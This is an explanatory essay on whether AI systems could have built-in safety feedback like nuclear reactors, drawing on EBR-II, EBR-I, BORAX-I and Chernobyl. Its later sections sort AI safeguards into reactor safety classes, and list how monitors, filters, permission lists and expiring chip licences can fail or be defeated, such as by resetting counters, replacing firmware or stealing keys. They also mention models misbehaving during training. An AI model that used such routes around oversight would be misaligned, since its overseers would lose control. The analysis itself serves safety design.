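# Can AI Systems Have Built-in Safety Feedback, as Some Nuclear Reactors Do?

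## How reactors limit their own power and how AI models are trained

Some nuclear reactors lose power as they overheat because of the physics of their fuel and structure, without needing a pump, signal or operator. The question is whether an AI system could similarly limit itself as its capability or uncertainty rises, instead of depending on safeguards that people add from outside.

### The chain reaction and reactivity

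A nuclear reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235, and splits it into two lighter ones, releasing energy and on average between two and three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei. The rest escape from the core or are absorbed without causing fission. Most power reactors also contain a moderator, commonly water, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235.

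A reactor's power depends on the balance of gains and losses from one generation of neutrons to the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, follows one generation through an example core in its training text *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019). The generation starts with 1,400 neutrons. A few cause fissions while still fast, which raises the count to 1,540. Then 31 leak out of the core. Nuclei in the fuel, mainly those of uranium-238, the heavier and more common form of uranium, capture another 167 while the neutrons are slowing down. Two more leak out. Of the 1,340 slow neutrons that remain, the fuel absorbs 696 and other materials absorb the rest. Those 696 produce 1,400 new neutrons, so the next generation starts at the same size.

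Engineers call the ratio between one generation and the previous one the multiplication factor, k. When k is exactly 1 the power is steady, and the reactor is "critical", a word that in this field carries no hint of danger. Reactivity measures the distance from that steady state:

reactivity = (k − 1) / k

Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity values are small, so engineers often express them in pcm, where 1 pcm is 0.00001. In a generation of 1,400 neutrons, a reactivity of 0.001, or 100 pcm, means a surplus of between one and two neutrons. Operators adjust reactivity mainly with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in many reactors with boron dissolved in the water. A scram is a rapid emergency shutdown that drives all the rods in at once.

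### Why delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable

How fast power climbs depends on how quickly the generations follow one another. Almost all fission neutrons are "prompt": they leave the splitting nucleus in about a hundred-trillionth of a second, and something absorbs them roughly 0.0001 second later. Suppose every neutron were of this kind and the reactivity stood at 0.001. Each generation would be a tenth of one per cent larger than the last, and ten thousand generations would fit into a second. The reactor period, meaning the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), is the neutron lifetime divided by the reactivity:

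0.0001 second / 0.001 = 0.1 second

After one second, power would have grown by a factor of e^10. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a lecture for engineering students at Brigham Young University, gives this as a 22,027-fold increase and describes it as far too rapid to control. By comparison, the control rods take four seconds to insert fully in the IAEA text's simulation of a scram.

Real reactors escape this because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, arrive late. They come from the radioactive decay of certain fission fragments, on average some 12.6 seconds after the fission itself. The share is tiny but the delay is so long that it dominates the average: 0.65 per cent of 12.6 seconds is about 0.08 second, some eight hundred times the prompt lifetime. So long as the reactivity stays below the delayed share, the chain reaction cannot grow without waiting for these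 stragglers. For that case the IAEA text gives the period as

period = l/ρ + (β − ρ)/(λρ)

where l is the prompt lifetime, ρ the reactivity, β the delayed share and λ the rate at which the relevant fragments decay, about 0.1 per second when power is rising. With the same reactivity of 0.001, the first term is still 0.1 second. The second is 0.0055 divided by 0.0001, or 55 seconds. BYU uses a simpler average and arrives at 83 seconds. Either way the period is about a minute, and power grows by one or two per cent a second. There is one wrinkle. The prompt neutrons still respond at once, so power first jumps by the factor β/(β − ρ), here about 18 per cent, and only then settles into the slow climb.

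This protection ends when the reactivity equals the delayed share. At that threshold, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, and the reactor is "prompt critical". Operator training material from the IAEA gives an example well above the threshold, with a reactivity of 0.012 and a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second. If nothing intervened, power would multiply by about 485 million in a tenth of a second. The threshold also falls as the fuel ages, because plutonium builds up and yields fewer delayed neutrons than uranium does. In an example in the 2019 text, the delayed share falls from 0.70 per cent with fresh fuel to 0.54 per cent at the end of the core's life.

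Delayed neutrons slow a rise in power but do not oppose it, so a reactor with no other protection would still run away, only more gradually. The slower rise gives control rods and operators time to act. *Effect of Delayed Neutrons on Reactor Control*, a teaching page on reactor physics, notes that it also gives the reactor's own temperature feedback time to take effect.

### How heat pushes back

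Built-in feedback is a response that comes from how a system is made and counteracts a dangerous change. The most important example in a reactor changes how many neutrons the fuel captures, which was 167 in the example above. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons most strongly at certain sharply defined energies, called resonances, and a neutron that is slowing down has to get past them. When the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster. A nucleus moving towards an oncoming neutron meets it at a higher relative energy, and a nucleus moving away meets it at a lower one, so a neutron whose energy is slightly off a resonance can now meet a nucleus at the resonance energy.

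The absorption peak thus becomes lower and wider, an effect called Doppler broadening. The lowering reduces absorption very little, because the fuel was already capturing nearly every neutron at the centre of the peak. The widening lets the fuel capture neutrons it would otherwise have missed. Total capture goes up, fewer neutrons reach the uranium-235, and power drops. In the example core, one extra capture in each generation would lower reactivity by about 75 pcm, which illustrates how little the fuel has to change. The response follows a change in power within milliseconds, because fission deposits its heat in the fuel itself and the heat doesn't have to travel elsewhere first.

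Thermal expansion of the water provides a second kind of feedback. As the water heats, it becomes less dense, which leaves less moderator between the fuel rods. The neutrons then slow down less effectively, and resonance capture absorbs more of them. Steam bubbles have the same effect, but stronger. This feedback is slower than the Doppler effect because heat must first pass from the fuel into the water.

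Whether this feedback is positive or negative also depends on the design. Water absorbs some neutrons as well as slowing them, so in a core with a lot of water relative to its fuel, making the water less dense strengthens the chain reaction. Most designers choose proportions that keep the feedback negative. In the type of reactor at Chernobyl, which used graphite as its moderator, steam bubbles in the cooling water raised reactivity.

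Solid fuel also expands, which lets more neutrons escape from the core. This matters little for the ceramic fuel in ordinary water-cooled reactors, but a good deal for the metal fuel in fast reactors (reactors with no moderator), such as the American test reactor EBR-II.

### The feedback equation

Engineers summarise each of these effects in a feedback coefficient, the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. Lumping them together gives a simple relation:

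reactivity = outside reactivity + coefficient × temperature rise

"Outside reactivity" is the disturbance that started the change, such as a control rod withdrawn too far. For example, the disturbance might be +100 pcm (0.001, as before) and the coefficient −3 pcm per °C, which is in the ordinary range for the fuel of a water-cooled reactor. Power starts to climb with a period of about a minute, and the core warms. Reactivity falls to 70 pcm at 10 °C above the starting temperature and to 40 pcm at 20 °C above. It reaches zero at 100/3, or about 33 °C above, and the rise stops there.

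The size of the coefficient matters as much as its sign. At −1 pcm per °C, the same disturbance would heat the core by 100 °C before the balance returned. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much heat the fuel and its casing can withstand. With a positive coefficient, the balance would not return, because each degree of warming would make the core heat up faster.

In the worked case, the reactor ends up hotter than before and, if the cooling is unchanged, at a higher power. Built-in feedback settles a reactor at a new level but does not by itself shut it down. The IAEA text describes this settling for an ordinary change of power. Operators withdraw rods, the temperature climbs, and the power levels off when the reactivity returns to zero. The text also describes a partial pump failure that halves the flow of cooling water within seconds. The water warms and reactivity drops, so the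 power falls. The fuel then cools, which adds reactivity back, and the reactor settles below full power, still running.

That last step shows a drawback of a negative coefficient, which resists cooling as well as heating. In the same text's simulation of a broken steam line, overly cold water enters the core, and power climbs quickly until a scram stops it. The feedback has the "safe" sign and works as physics dictates, but it responds to temperature, which for a short time is a poor guide to danger.

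Reactors also produce heat that reactivity does not control. Fission fragments keep decaying after the chain reaction stops, and just after a scram they still give off about 6 per cent of full-power heat. In a plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts. Without enough cooling, this heat can melt the core even if the reactor has limited its own fission power.

### What "inherent", "passive" and "active" mean

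Vendors and engineers had used terms such as "inherently safe" loosely for years before the IAEA held a meeting on the subject in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988. The meeting led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). One of its tests for a good definition was that no one could use it to call the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plants inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents.

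The document, which drew on Trevor Kletz's work on chemical plants, calls a safety characteristic "inherent" only if the basic choice of materials and design concept eliminates a particular hazard. Its example is a plant with nothing combustible in it, which cannot burn whatever else goes wrong. This safety is absolute in the sense that it does not depend on a device that could fail or on an estimated probability.

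Where a hazard remains, designers have to add engineered safeguards, which are either passive or active. A passive component needs no external input to operate, and all other components are active. Defining "passive" as having no moving parts was considered first but rejected because check valves and rupture discs, which do move, would have been awkward exceptions.

The IAEA lists three things a safeguard needs to change from its normal state to its protective one. It needs a trigger, which the IAEA calls "intelligence" and which can be a signal or a change in a physical condition. It also needs power or some other motive force to carry out the change, and the means to keep operating afterwards. A safeguard is passive when it supplies all three itself.

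In practice passivity comes in degrees, and the document distinguishes four.

| Category | What the safeguard may involve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | No external signal or power, no moving parts, no moving fluid | The metal casing around the fuel; a hardened building |
| B | As A, but a fluid may move | Cooling by water or air that circulates because warm fluid rises |
| C | As B, but mechanical parts may also move | Spring-loaded relief valves; water tanks that discharge through check valves |
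| D | An external signal may start the action, which then runs passively on stored energy | Control rods that drop under gravity after an automatic trip signal |

Category D is the borderline case. Its definition requires the starting energy to come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas, and excludes systems started by hand. A scram can therefore count as passive if the rods simply fall, even though a sensor and some logic must release them first.

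The first of two warnings that accompany these definitions is against calling any entire plant or reactor inherently safe. To be inherently safe without qualification, a power reactor would have to be free of radioactive fission products and their decay heat, spare reactivity that could feed a surge in power, and energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and reactive chemicals. The document describes this as apparently impossible at practical sizes. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) repeats the advice and still treats the 1991 categories as the most common reference for passive systems.

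The second warning is that passive devices are not necessarily reliable. They avoid some causes of failure, notably power cuts and operators who do nothing, but they can still break, and people can still tamper with them. A higher category is also not automatically better. Active systems with variable controls can work more precisely, which the IAEA thinks may be particularly desirable during an accident.

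Doppler broadening fits awkwardly into this scheme. It counteracts the hazard of excess reactivity rather than removing it, so it is not "inherent" in the strict sense. Nor is it an engineered device with a normal state and a protective state, and none of the document's examples of passive features is a reactivity feedback. Reactor engineers nevertheless routinely call such feedback inherent, because it comes with the fuel and nobody can switch it off. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller set out to create an "inherently safe" research reactor, one that would settle undamaged into a stable state after someone had abruptly withdrawn all its control rods. That reactor, later sold as TRIGA, still contained radioactive material and a chain reaction, but a large negative temperature coefficient protected it against power surges.

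The word therefore covers both hazard elimination, which removes a danger, and built-in feedback, which counteracts a danger that is still present. An eliminated hazard needs no further calculation, but feedback has a sign, a strength and a speed, any of which can turn out to be inadequate.

### How developers train AI models

Today this question mostly concerns large language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers write a training procedure that sets the parameters, rather than programming the model's behaviour line by line.

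Training begins with pretraining, in which the network reads passages from a very large collection of text and predicts the next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help with prediction. Capability, meaning how well a system can carry out difficult tasks regardless of their purpose, comes largely from this stage. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions.

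Everything after that is called post-training. Developers usually train the model first to imitate examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. For example, if the model writes ten programs for the same task and three pass the tests, those three earn a high score, or reward. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like those three more likely and outputs like the other seven less likely. Rewards may also come from checking the answer to a mathematics problem, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

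In all of these cases the score is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want but may not match it. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in a way the tests didn't cover. Any mismatch matters more as optimisation pressure increases, meaning that training or search pushes the system harder towards high scores.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It receives a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. Developers put many safeguards in this software, including limits on what the agent may access, monitors that can halt it, and points at which a human must approve the next step.

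Training is already a kind of feedback loop, since errors lead to corrections that reduce later errors. These corrections reduce prediction error and increase reward, which generally makes the model more capable. But neither measure ordinarily includes a term that counteracts growth in capability.

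## When built-in reactor feedback worked and when it failed

### EBR-II: two shutdowns without a scram

EBR-II was a test reactor in Idaho that Argonne National Laboratory ran from 1964 to 1994. Its metal fuel produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in one large pool of liquid sodium. On 3 April 1986 the staff bypassed the scrams (emergency shutdowns) that respond to a loss of flow, then cut the power to the coolant pumps while the reactor was running at full power. They then returned to full power and stopped the flow in the separate sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam generator. Both times the reactor shut itself down without a scram or any action by the operators. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports no damage to the core or the plant.

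Most of the feedback came from thermal expansion. As the pumps slowed, the sodium in the core heated up and warmed the metal around it. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, list several such effects: the core widens and lengthens, the fuel assemblies bend, and the shafts that hold the control rods grow longer. Together these changes let more neutrons escape or be absorbed, so the chain reaction died away. Temperatures rose temporarily to a level that Sumner and Wei call high but acceptable. The sodium then kept circulating on its own, because hot sodium rises, and carried off the decay heat.

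Argonne worked up to this test gradually. It was the last of nineteen numbered tests in which the pumps stopped without a scram. The first six, in May 1985, started from about 17 per cent power. Later ones started from half power or more, and some used electronic controls to slow the pumps more gently than they would have slowed on their own. In the final three, the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop, and the starting power was 70, 90 and then 100 per cent. The predicted peak temperatures of the fuel's metal casing, with an allowance for uncertainty, were 713, 774 and 802 °C. The normal limit for such an event was 715 °C. To justify exceeding it, the staff heated fuel in furnaces and then ran a special fuel test in the reactor until a casing split, which released some gas but did no further harm.

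The peak temperature depended heavily on how quickly the pumps stopped. In a full-power test with a 300-second slowdown, the predicted peak was only 672 °C. Even the 95-second slowdown required an upgrade that kept each pump connected to its spinning motor-generator set, whose stored energy continued to drive the pump. EBR-II's result therefore depended partly on engineering as well as on the physics of its core.

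Planchon and colleagues conclude that tests with small disturbances, together with simple calculations, were highly reliable indications of how the full-power tests would go. In some of these small tests, the staff changed the coolant flow by up to 30 per cent in either direction without adjusting the power themselves. The power rose and fell with the flow, so the temperature of the sodium leaving the core changed little. In others, they varied the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The staff used the results to set the feedback coefficients in the computer model, and repeated the tests shortly before the final runs to check that the core still behaved the same way.

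The staff also kept a backup during the pump tests, a special scram that would have shut the reactor down if an instrumented fuel assembly became too hot. This mattered because the analysis showed that feedback alone would not have kept temperatures within limits if both pumps had stopped abruptly during one of the higher-power tests. In the heat-sink test, by contrast, the normal scrams stayed connected. The staff blocked only the automatic opening of the emergency coolers, and the power fell so promptly that they did not need to bypass anything else.

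### Working out how much warming EBR-II needed

For the heat-sink test, Planchon and colleagues measure reactivity in dollars ($). One dollar equals the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, so a reactor at +1 $ is prompt critical.

As EBR-II goes from zero to full power, its core heats up and loses 0.30 $ of reactivity, which the operators make up by withdrawing control rods. When the power falls back to zero, the same 0.30 $ returns. Something else has to take it away again, or the chain reaction will pick up. In this test it was the warming of the sodium that entered the core. Each degree Fahrenheit removed 0.004 $, as the structure supporting the fuel and other core materials expanded. The warming needed was therefore

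0.30 $ / 0.004 $ per °F = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

By the time the incoming sodium had warmed by about that much, fission power was close to zero. (The paper also gives the coefficient as 0.0022 $ per °C, but this is a conversion error and the correct figure is 0.0072 $.) The sodium at the top of the core cooled during the test because the power fell faster than the pool warmed.

The outcome depends on the ratio between the two effects. Strong Doppler feedback helps against a power surge but makes an accident of this kind worse. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly, so at full power it runs much hotter than metal fuel. It therefore cools more when the power drops, and the Doppler effect adds back more reactivity. For example, with the same coefficient for the incoming sodium, cancelling 1.20 $ instead of 0.30 $ would require the sodium to warm by 300 °F (167 °C).

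The other limit concerned the control rods. Planchon and colleagues calculated that if a rod ran out of the core during a pump test, it could "easily overpower" the feedback and cause unacceptable temperatures. The normal protection against this would not have worked from low power and low flow. The staff therefore cut the electricity to the motors that move the rods, but left the scram able to drive them in. EBR-II could cope with losing its cooling only if nothing was adding reactivity from outside at the same time.

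### EBR-I: fuel that bent the wrong way

Argonne had learned about feedback from an accident at EBR-I, EBR-II's much smaller predecessor on the same Idaho site. On 29 November 1955, a test melted between 40 and 50 per cent of EBR-I's core, which was about the size of a football. Kittel, Novick and Buchanan took the core apart and reported the damage in *The EBR-I Meltdown* (1957). The test was part of an effort to explain a known fault. According to the paper, operators noticed that the reactor's positive temperature coefficient had increased after the laboratory installed its second core in 1954.

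Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter of the site's official history, describes how Walter Zinn, who led the work, set up the experiment. He wanted to heat the fuel to 500 °C and see whether it would lose reactivity. To get it that hot, he shut off the normal flow of coolant and disconnected the safety trips that would have stopped the reactor too early. He had warned the Atomic Energy Commission that the core could melt unless someone timed the scram perfectly.

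*Analysis of EBR-1 core meltdown* (Brittan, 1958) uses the power record to reconstruct what followed. For about two minutes the power climbed steadily at a reactivity of 110 pcm, with a period of about 54 seconds. Then the fuel began to heat up appreciably. Over the next three minutes reactivity rose to about 500 pcm and the period shrank to less than a second. An assistant who had misunderstood an instruction started the shutdown with a slow control rod instead of the faster system, which delayed it by two seconds. The operator then pressed the right button, and the uranium blanket around the core dropped away. By then the power was rising toward a peak of roughly 9,000 kilowatts.

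The cause was mechanical. The fuel rods were hotter on one side, and since the reactor held them at both ends, they bowed towards that side. This brought the uranium closer together and raised reactivity. Engineers call this kind of feedback "prompt" because it acts as soon as the fuel warms.

EBR-I did have a feedback that worked in the safe direction. Touran (2022) explains that heat also made the plate holding the tops of the rods bend into a shallow cup, which spread the rods apart. But the plate did this only after it had warmed up, so if the fuel heated first, the rods squeezed together before the plate could spread them. This explanation may be incomplete, because Lellouche (1975) found in *The EBR-I Incident* that calculations fit the record far better if the coolant's feedback was also positive late in the accident.

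Brittan's calculations did not support a more hopeful reading, in which the melting core had expanded and so shut itself down, like a natural fuse. The falling blanket had ended the surge after a total energy release of about 14,000 kilowatt-seconds. He estimated that if expansion alone had had to stop the surge, the total would have been at least 25,000, with more than half of the core above 1,400 °C.

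However, the fault lay in the core's design rather than in this type of reactor. The next core held its fuel rods rigid, and Argonne National Laboratory's *EBR-I, Mark III* reports that it eliminated the bowing. The new core later ran at full power with no sign of the old instability.

### BORAX-I: feedback that came too late

From the start, BORAX-I had feedback that counteracted increases in power. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, believed that steam from boiling water would slow the chain reaction in an overheating reactor and eventually stop it. Many engineers feared that bubbles would instead make a reactor erratic. To find out, Argonne sank BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor, into the ground in the Idaho desert in 1953 and ran it from a trailer half a mile away.

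In the tests described in Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, the crew brought the reactor to a steady power of about one watt and then used springs to fire a control rod out of the bottom of the core. Power shot up until the fuel plates were hot enough to boil the water next to them. The steam pushed water out of the core, and the power collapsed. If the crew did nothing further, the power then settled between 1 and 10 megawatts, with just enough steam in the core to cancel the reactivity they had added.

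The feedback worked over a wide range of periods. In 1953, with the water already at boiling point, the crew tried periods as short as 5 milliseconds. The 5-millisecond test threw water about thirty feet into the air and bent the fuel plates, but did not come close to melting them. In 1954, with cool water in the tank, the crew tried periods from about 130 milliseconds down to 13. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the results suggested that boiling-water reactors might be "inherently" safe.

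Untermyer also wanted to show that such a reactor could be pushed beyond its safe limits. On 22 July 1954 the crew ejected a rod worth about 4 per cent in reactivity (4,000 pcm), roughly six times the prompt-critical threshold. The reactor period was 2.6 milliseconds. Argonne had used the earlier tests to predict an energy release of about 80 megawatt-seconds, enough to melt some 4 per cent of the fuel plates. The actual release was about 135 megawatt-seconds and melted most of the core. The explosion burst the reactor tank and scattered pieces of fuel for 200 to 300 feet.

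The feedback was not too weak, at least on paper. Dietrich gives a calculated void coefficient of −0.27 per cent for each per cent of the core's water that turns to steam. Cancelling 4 per cent of reactivity would therefore take

4 / 0.27 = about 15 per cent steam

which was within the range the calculation covered. High-speed film also shows that the surge was over before the core flew apart. A flash lasting about 3 milliseconds lit up the tank and went out before any debris appeared.

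The feedback acted too late because it took time for the fuel to heat the water and for steam to displace it. Power grows by about 8 per cent during each millisecond of delay when the period is 13 milliseconds, and by about 47 per cent when it is 2.6 milliseconds. By the time the steam had stopped the rise in power, the fuel already contained enough heat to melt.

The milder tests also gave little warning. Dietrich attributes the missed forecast to the uncertainty of extrapolating from very few earlier results. Later researchers noted that the outcome changed abruptly from slightly warped fuel plates to violent destruction somewhere between reactor periods of about 8 and 2.6 milliseconds. Small tests predicted EBR-II's behaviour well because its large tests involved the same processes at higher temperatures, whereas BORAX-I's final test took the fuel into conditions that no earlier test had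 reached.

### Chernobyl: feedback that changed with the state of the reactor

Twenty-three days after the EBR-II tests, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on a turbine generator. When they shut the turbine off, the four coolant pumps it was powering slowed down. Less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. This loss of flow added reactivity, whereas the one at EBR-II had shut the reactor down.

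The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a graphite moderator, so losing water mostly meant losing something that absorbed neutrons. Whether steam raised or lowered reactivity overall depended on what else was in the core. Calculations made after the accident, which appear in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), show how far the answer could shift:

| State of the core | Effect of 1 per cent more steam | Effect of losing all the water |
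|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel | −13 pcm | −2 $ |
| Steady operation with regular refuelling | +20 to +25 pcm | +4 to +5 $ |

The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative in both states. A new RBMK contained fixed absorbers, which operators were allowed to remove as the fuel burned up. Removing them pushed the coefficient in the positive direction and made it very sensitive to how many control rods were in the core. Other effects still kept the total response to a rise in power negative in normal operation, but not on the night of the accident. The reactor was then running at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods to keep it going.

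In doing so, they broke a plant rule that required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They understood the rule as a way of keeping the power evenly spread, and did not know that the number of rods also determined whether the feedback was positive or negative. They also could not easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

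The emergency shutdown (scram) itself began by adding reactivity at the bottom of the core. Most control rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

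The IAEA thinks the scram was probably a decisive factor, though it says nobody knows for certain what started the final surge. It adds that the exact trigger hardly matters, because any of several faults could have caused much the same accident. Power rose to around 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

Engineers later rebuilt the control rods, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds and added a faster emergency system. They also put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core and used more highly enriched fuel, which greatly reduced the void effect, to about +1 $. Because the effect is still positive, the remaining RBMKs still rely on engineered safeguards to deal with it.

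### Five conditions for a self-limiting mechanism

A feedback mechanism can do well in most respects and still fail in an important one, as BORAX-I's did. Together, the four reactors suggest five conditions.

1. It must have the right sign. The response has to oppose the dangerous change, and where several responses compete, as in EBR-I, their sum has to oppose it at every moment and not just once things have settled.

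2. It must be strong enough. In terms of the feedback equation, the coefficient multiplied by the largest temperature rise the reactor can survive has to be at least as large as the disturbance. EBR-II's heat-sink test met this condition with 42 °C of warming.

3. It must be fast enough. The delay before it acts has to be short compared with the time in which the danger grows, or the damage will be done before the balance returns.

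4. It must hold across operating states. This includes states that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot recognise. A successful test supports a claim about other conditions only if the same processes are at work in them.

5. It must resist being overridden. No operator, control system or outside influence should be able to switch it off or to push harder than it can push back. EBR-II did not meet this condition through its physics alone, which is why its staff disconnected the motors on the control rods.

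## What built-in feedback would mean for an AI system

Applying the five conditions to an AI system first requires deciding which quantity rises and which should fall in response. In a reactor, temperature rises and reactivity falls. For an AI system, the natural candidates for the rising quantity are capability and uncertainty, and the quantity that should fall is the expected harm from the system's actions.

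### Expected harm and its feedback coefficient

Expected harm is the average damage from a system's actions, counting rare disasters as well as common mishaps. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the standard formula for a year's risk as a sum:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each f is the yearly frequency of one kind of accident, and each c is the damage it causes. They consider the calculation impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the possible accidents or estimate how often each would happen, especially when attackers adapt. The formula is still useful for asking whether the total rises or falls.

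An AI feedback coefficient can take the same form as a reactor's:

coefficient = change in expected harm / change in capability

If the coefficient is negative, a more capable version of a system does less expected harm than its predecessor when people use both in the same way. Capability has no agreed unit, so the size of the coefficient means little. The practical way to find its sign is to compare successive models.

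Uncertainty can replace capability in the formula. For example, when a medical model is given a case of a disease missing from its training data, the sign is negative if it refers the case to a doctor who knows the disease, and positive if it prescribes as readily as it would for a cold, because its mistakes then multiply and nothing limits them. More capable systems usually predict better and have less to be uncertain about, so a safeguard that responds only to uncertainty may weaken as capability grows.

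Reactor feedback reduces the power itself, but under this definition a negative AI coefficient lets capability grow and requires only that harm falls as capability increases.

The response also has to come from how the system is made. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. This is a kind of feedback, since a sign of danger slowed development, but it depended on managers who noticed the problem and chose to act. It therefore resembles the action of a reactor's operator rather than the built-in response of its fuel.

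### Capacity and tendency

Expected harm has two factors. Capacity is how much damage a system can do, and tendency is how likely it is to act harmfully, whether by mistake or in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. For a single task:

expected harm = tendency × capacity

A system can improve on tendency and still become more dangerous, as in this invented example:

Older model: 1 harmful action in 1,000 tasks × $1,000 of damage = $1 per task

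Newer model: 1 harmful action in 10,000 tasks × $100,000 of damage = $10 per task

The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, but its expected harm per task is ten times higher. To match the older model's expected harm, it would have to misbehave only once in 100,000 tasks. If people trusted it with five times as many tasks, its total expected harm would be fifty times higher.

For small steps in capability, the change splits into two parts:

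change in expected harm = (tendency × change in capacity) + (capacity × change in tendency)

The first part is usually positive, because the skills that let a model repair software also help it break into software. There are exceptions, such as when a more capable model detects and undoes its own mistake before much damage is done. Otherwise the opposing response has to come from the second part. The outcome depends on the sum of the two parts, as it did in EBR-I, where one feedback opposed the rise in power and another increased it. The second part also grows with capacity, so the same small lapse in behaviour does more harm in a stronger model.

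Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses capabilities and propensities separately. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and makes separate claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, also treats possible sources of misalignment separately from relevant capabilities, such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. The August report includes among its limitations that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change could be hard to predict, as it was for the BORAX-I reactor, whose milder tests gave little warning of the violent change in its final test.

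### Sorting AI safeguards into the reactor classes

Most existing AI safeguards fall into the same classes as reactor safeguards.

| Class | Reactor example | AI example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard elimination | A plant with nothing combustible in it | An agent on a computer with no network connection, which cannot attack machines over the internet | Someone connects the computer |
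| Built-in feedback | Doppler broadening in the fuel | A model that attempts less as its predictions become less certain | The model is confident when it should not be, or further training weakens the response |
| Passive safety | Water tanks that discharge through check valves | Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them; access rules that deny anything not on a list | People renew by habit, or the list grows too long |
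| Active safety | Powered pumps and automatic trip systems | Monitors, output filters and human review | The monitor misses the danger or responds too late |

A system that denies requests by default can block a harmful one without recognising it as harmful. For example, if an agent is allowed only to read three folders and run five commands, any other request fails, whether or not it is harmful. An output filter blocks only what it identifies as dangerous, so a new kind of danger gets through until someone updates the filter to recognise it.

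Some arrangements combine classes. For example, a monitor might cancel an agent's permissions when something looks wrong. The detection is active, but once the permissions are cancelled, no further action is needed to deny the agent access. This resembles the IAEA's category D, in which a signal releases the control rods and gravity pulls them into the core.

Trained refusals are harder to classify. A model's refusal to write malicious software comes from its parameters, much as the Doppler response comes from reactor fuel itself. But the refusal responds to the content of a request, and it need not become stronger as the model becomes more capable. It would count as built-in feedback only if it became more reliable as the model became able to do more damage. Anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the refusal, whereas no reactor operator can change how uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

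### How an expiring hardware licence would work

An expiring licence for the chips that run AI models would be a passive safeguard. The issuer, perhaps a regulator or the chip's manufacturer, holds a secret digital key, and each chip contains a matching public key that can check the issuer's signature but cannot produce one. The issuer signs each licence, a short file that grants one named chip an allowance, such as 30 days of running time. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, checks the signature and the chip's identity, then loads the allowance into a counter that falls as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops heavy computation or slows down until a new licence arrives.

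The chip enters its protective state when it stops receiving signals from outside, so nobody has to send a shutdown command, and cutting the chip's connection cannot keep it running. An ordinary remote off switch depends on a shutdown signal and fails if someone blocks that signal.

The response is slow, however. If the issuer becomes worried on day 10 of a 30-day licence, the chip can run for another 20 days. With one-day licences the longest wait would be a day, but a brief fault at the issuer could then needlessly stop every licensed data centre.

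The licence also depends on nobody being able to reset the counter, replace the firmware or steal the signing key. Because an owner can copy a model to another machine, older chips without the mechanism must not offer an easy alternative. Above all, the issuer has to refuse renewal when there is good reason to. The licence expires automatically, but deciding not to renew it takes human judgement and information about what the model is doing. The chip counts hours the same way whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so the licence contains no feedback from capability or uncertainty.

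### Earlier attempts to borrow from safety engineering

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney looked for machine-learning counterparts to four general strategies of safety engineering. He defined safety as reducing both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. Ordinary training addresses only the expected harms, because it minimises average error on examples that may not resemble the cases a system later handles.

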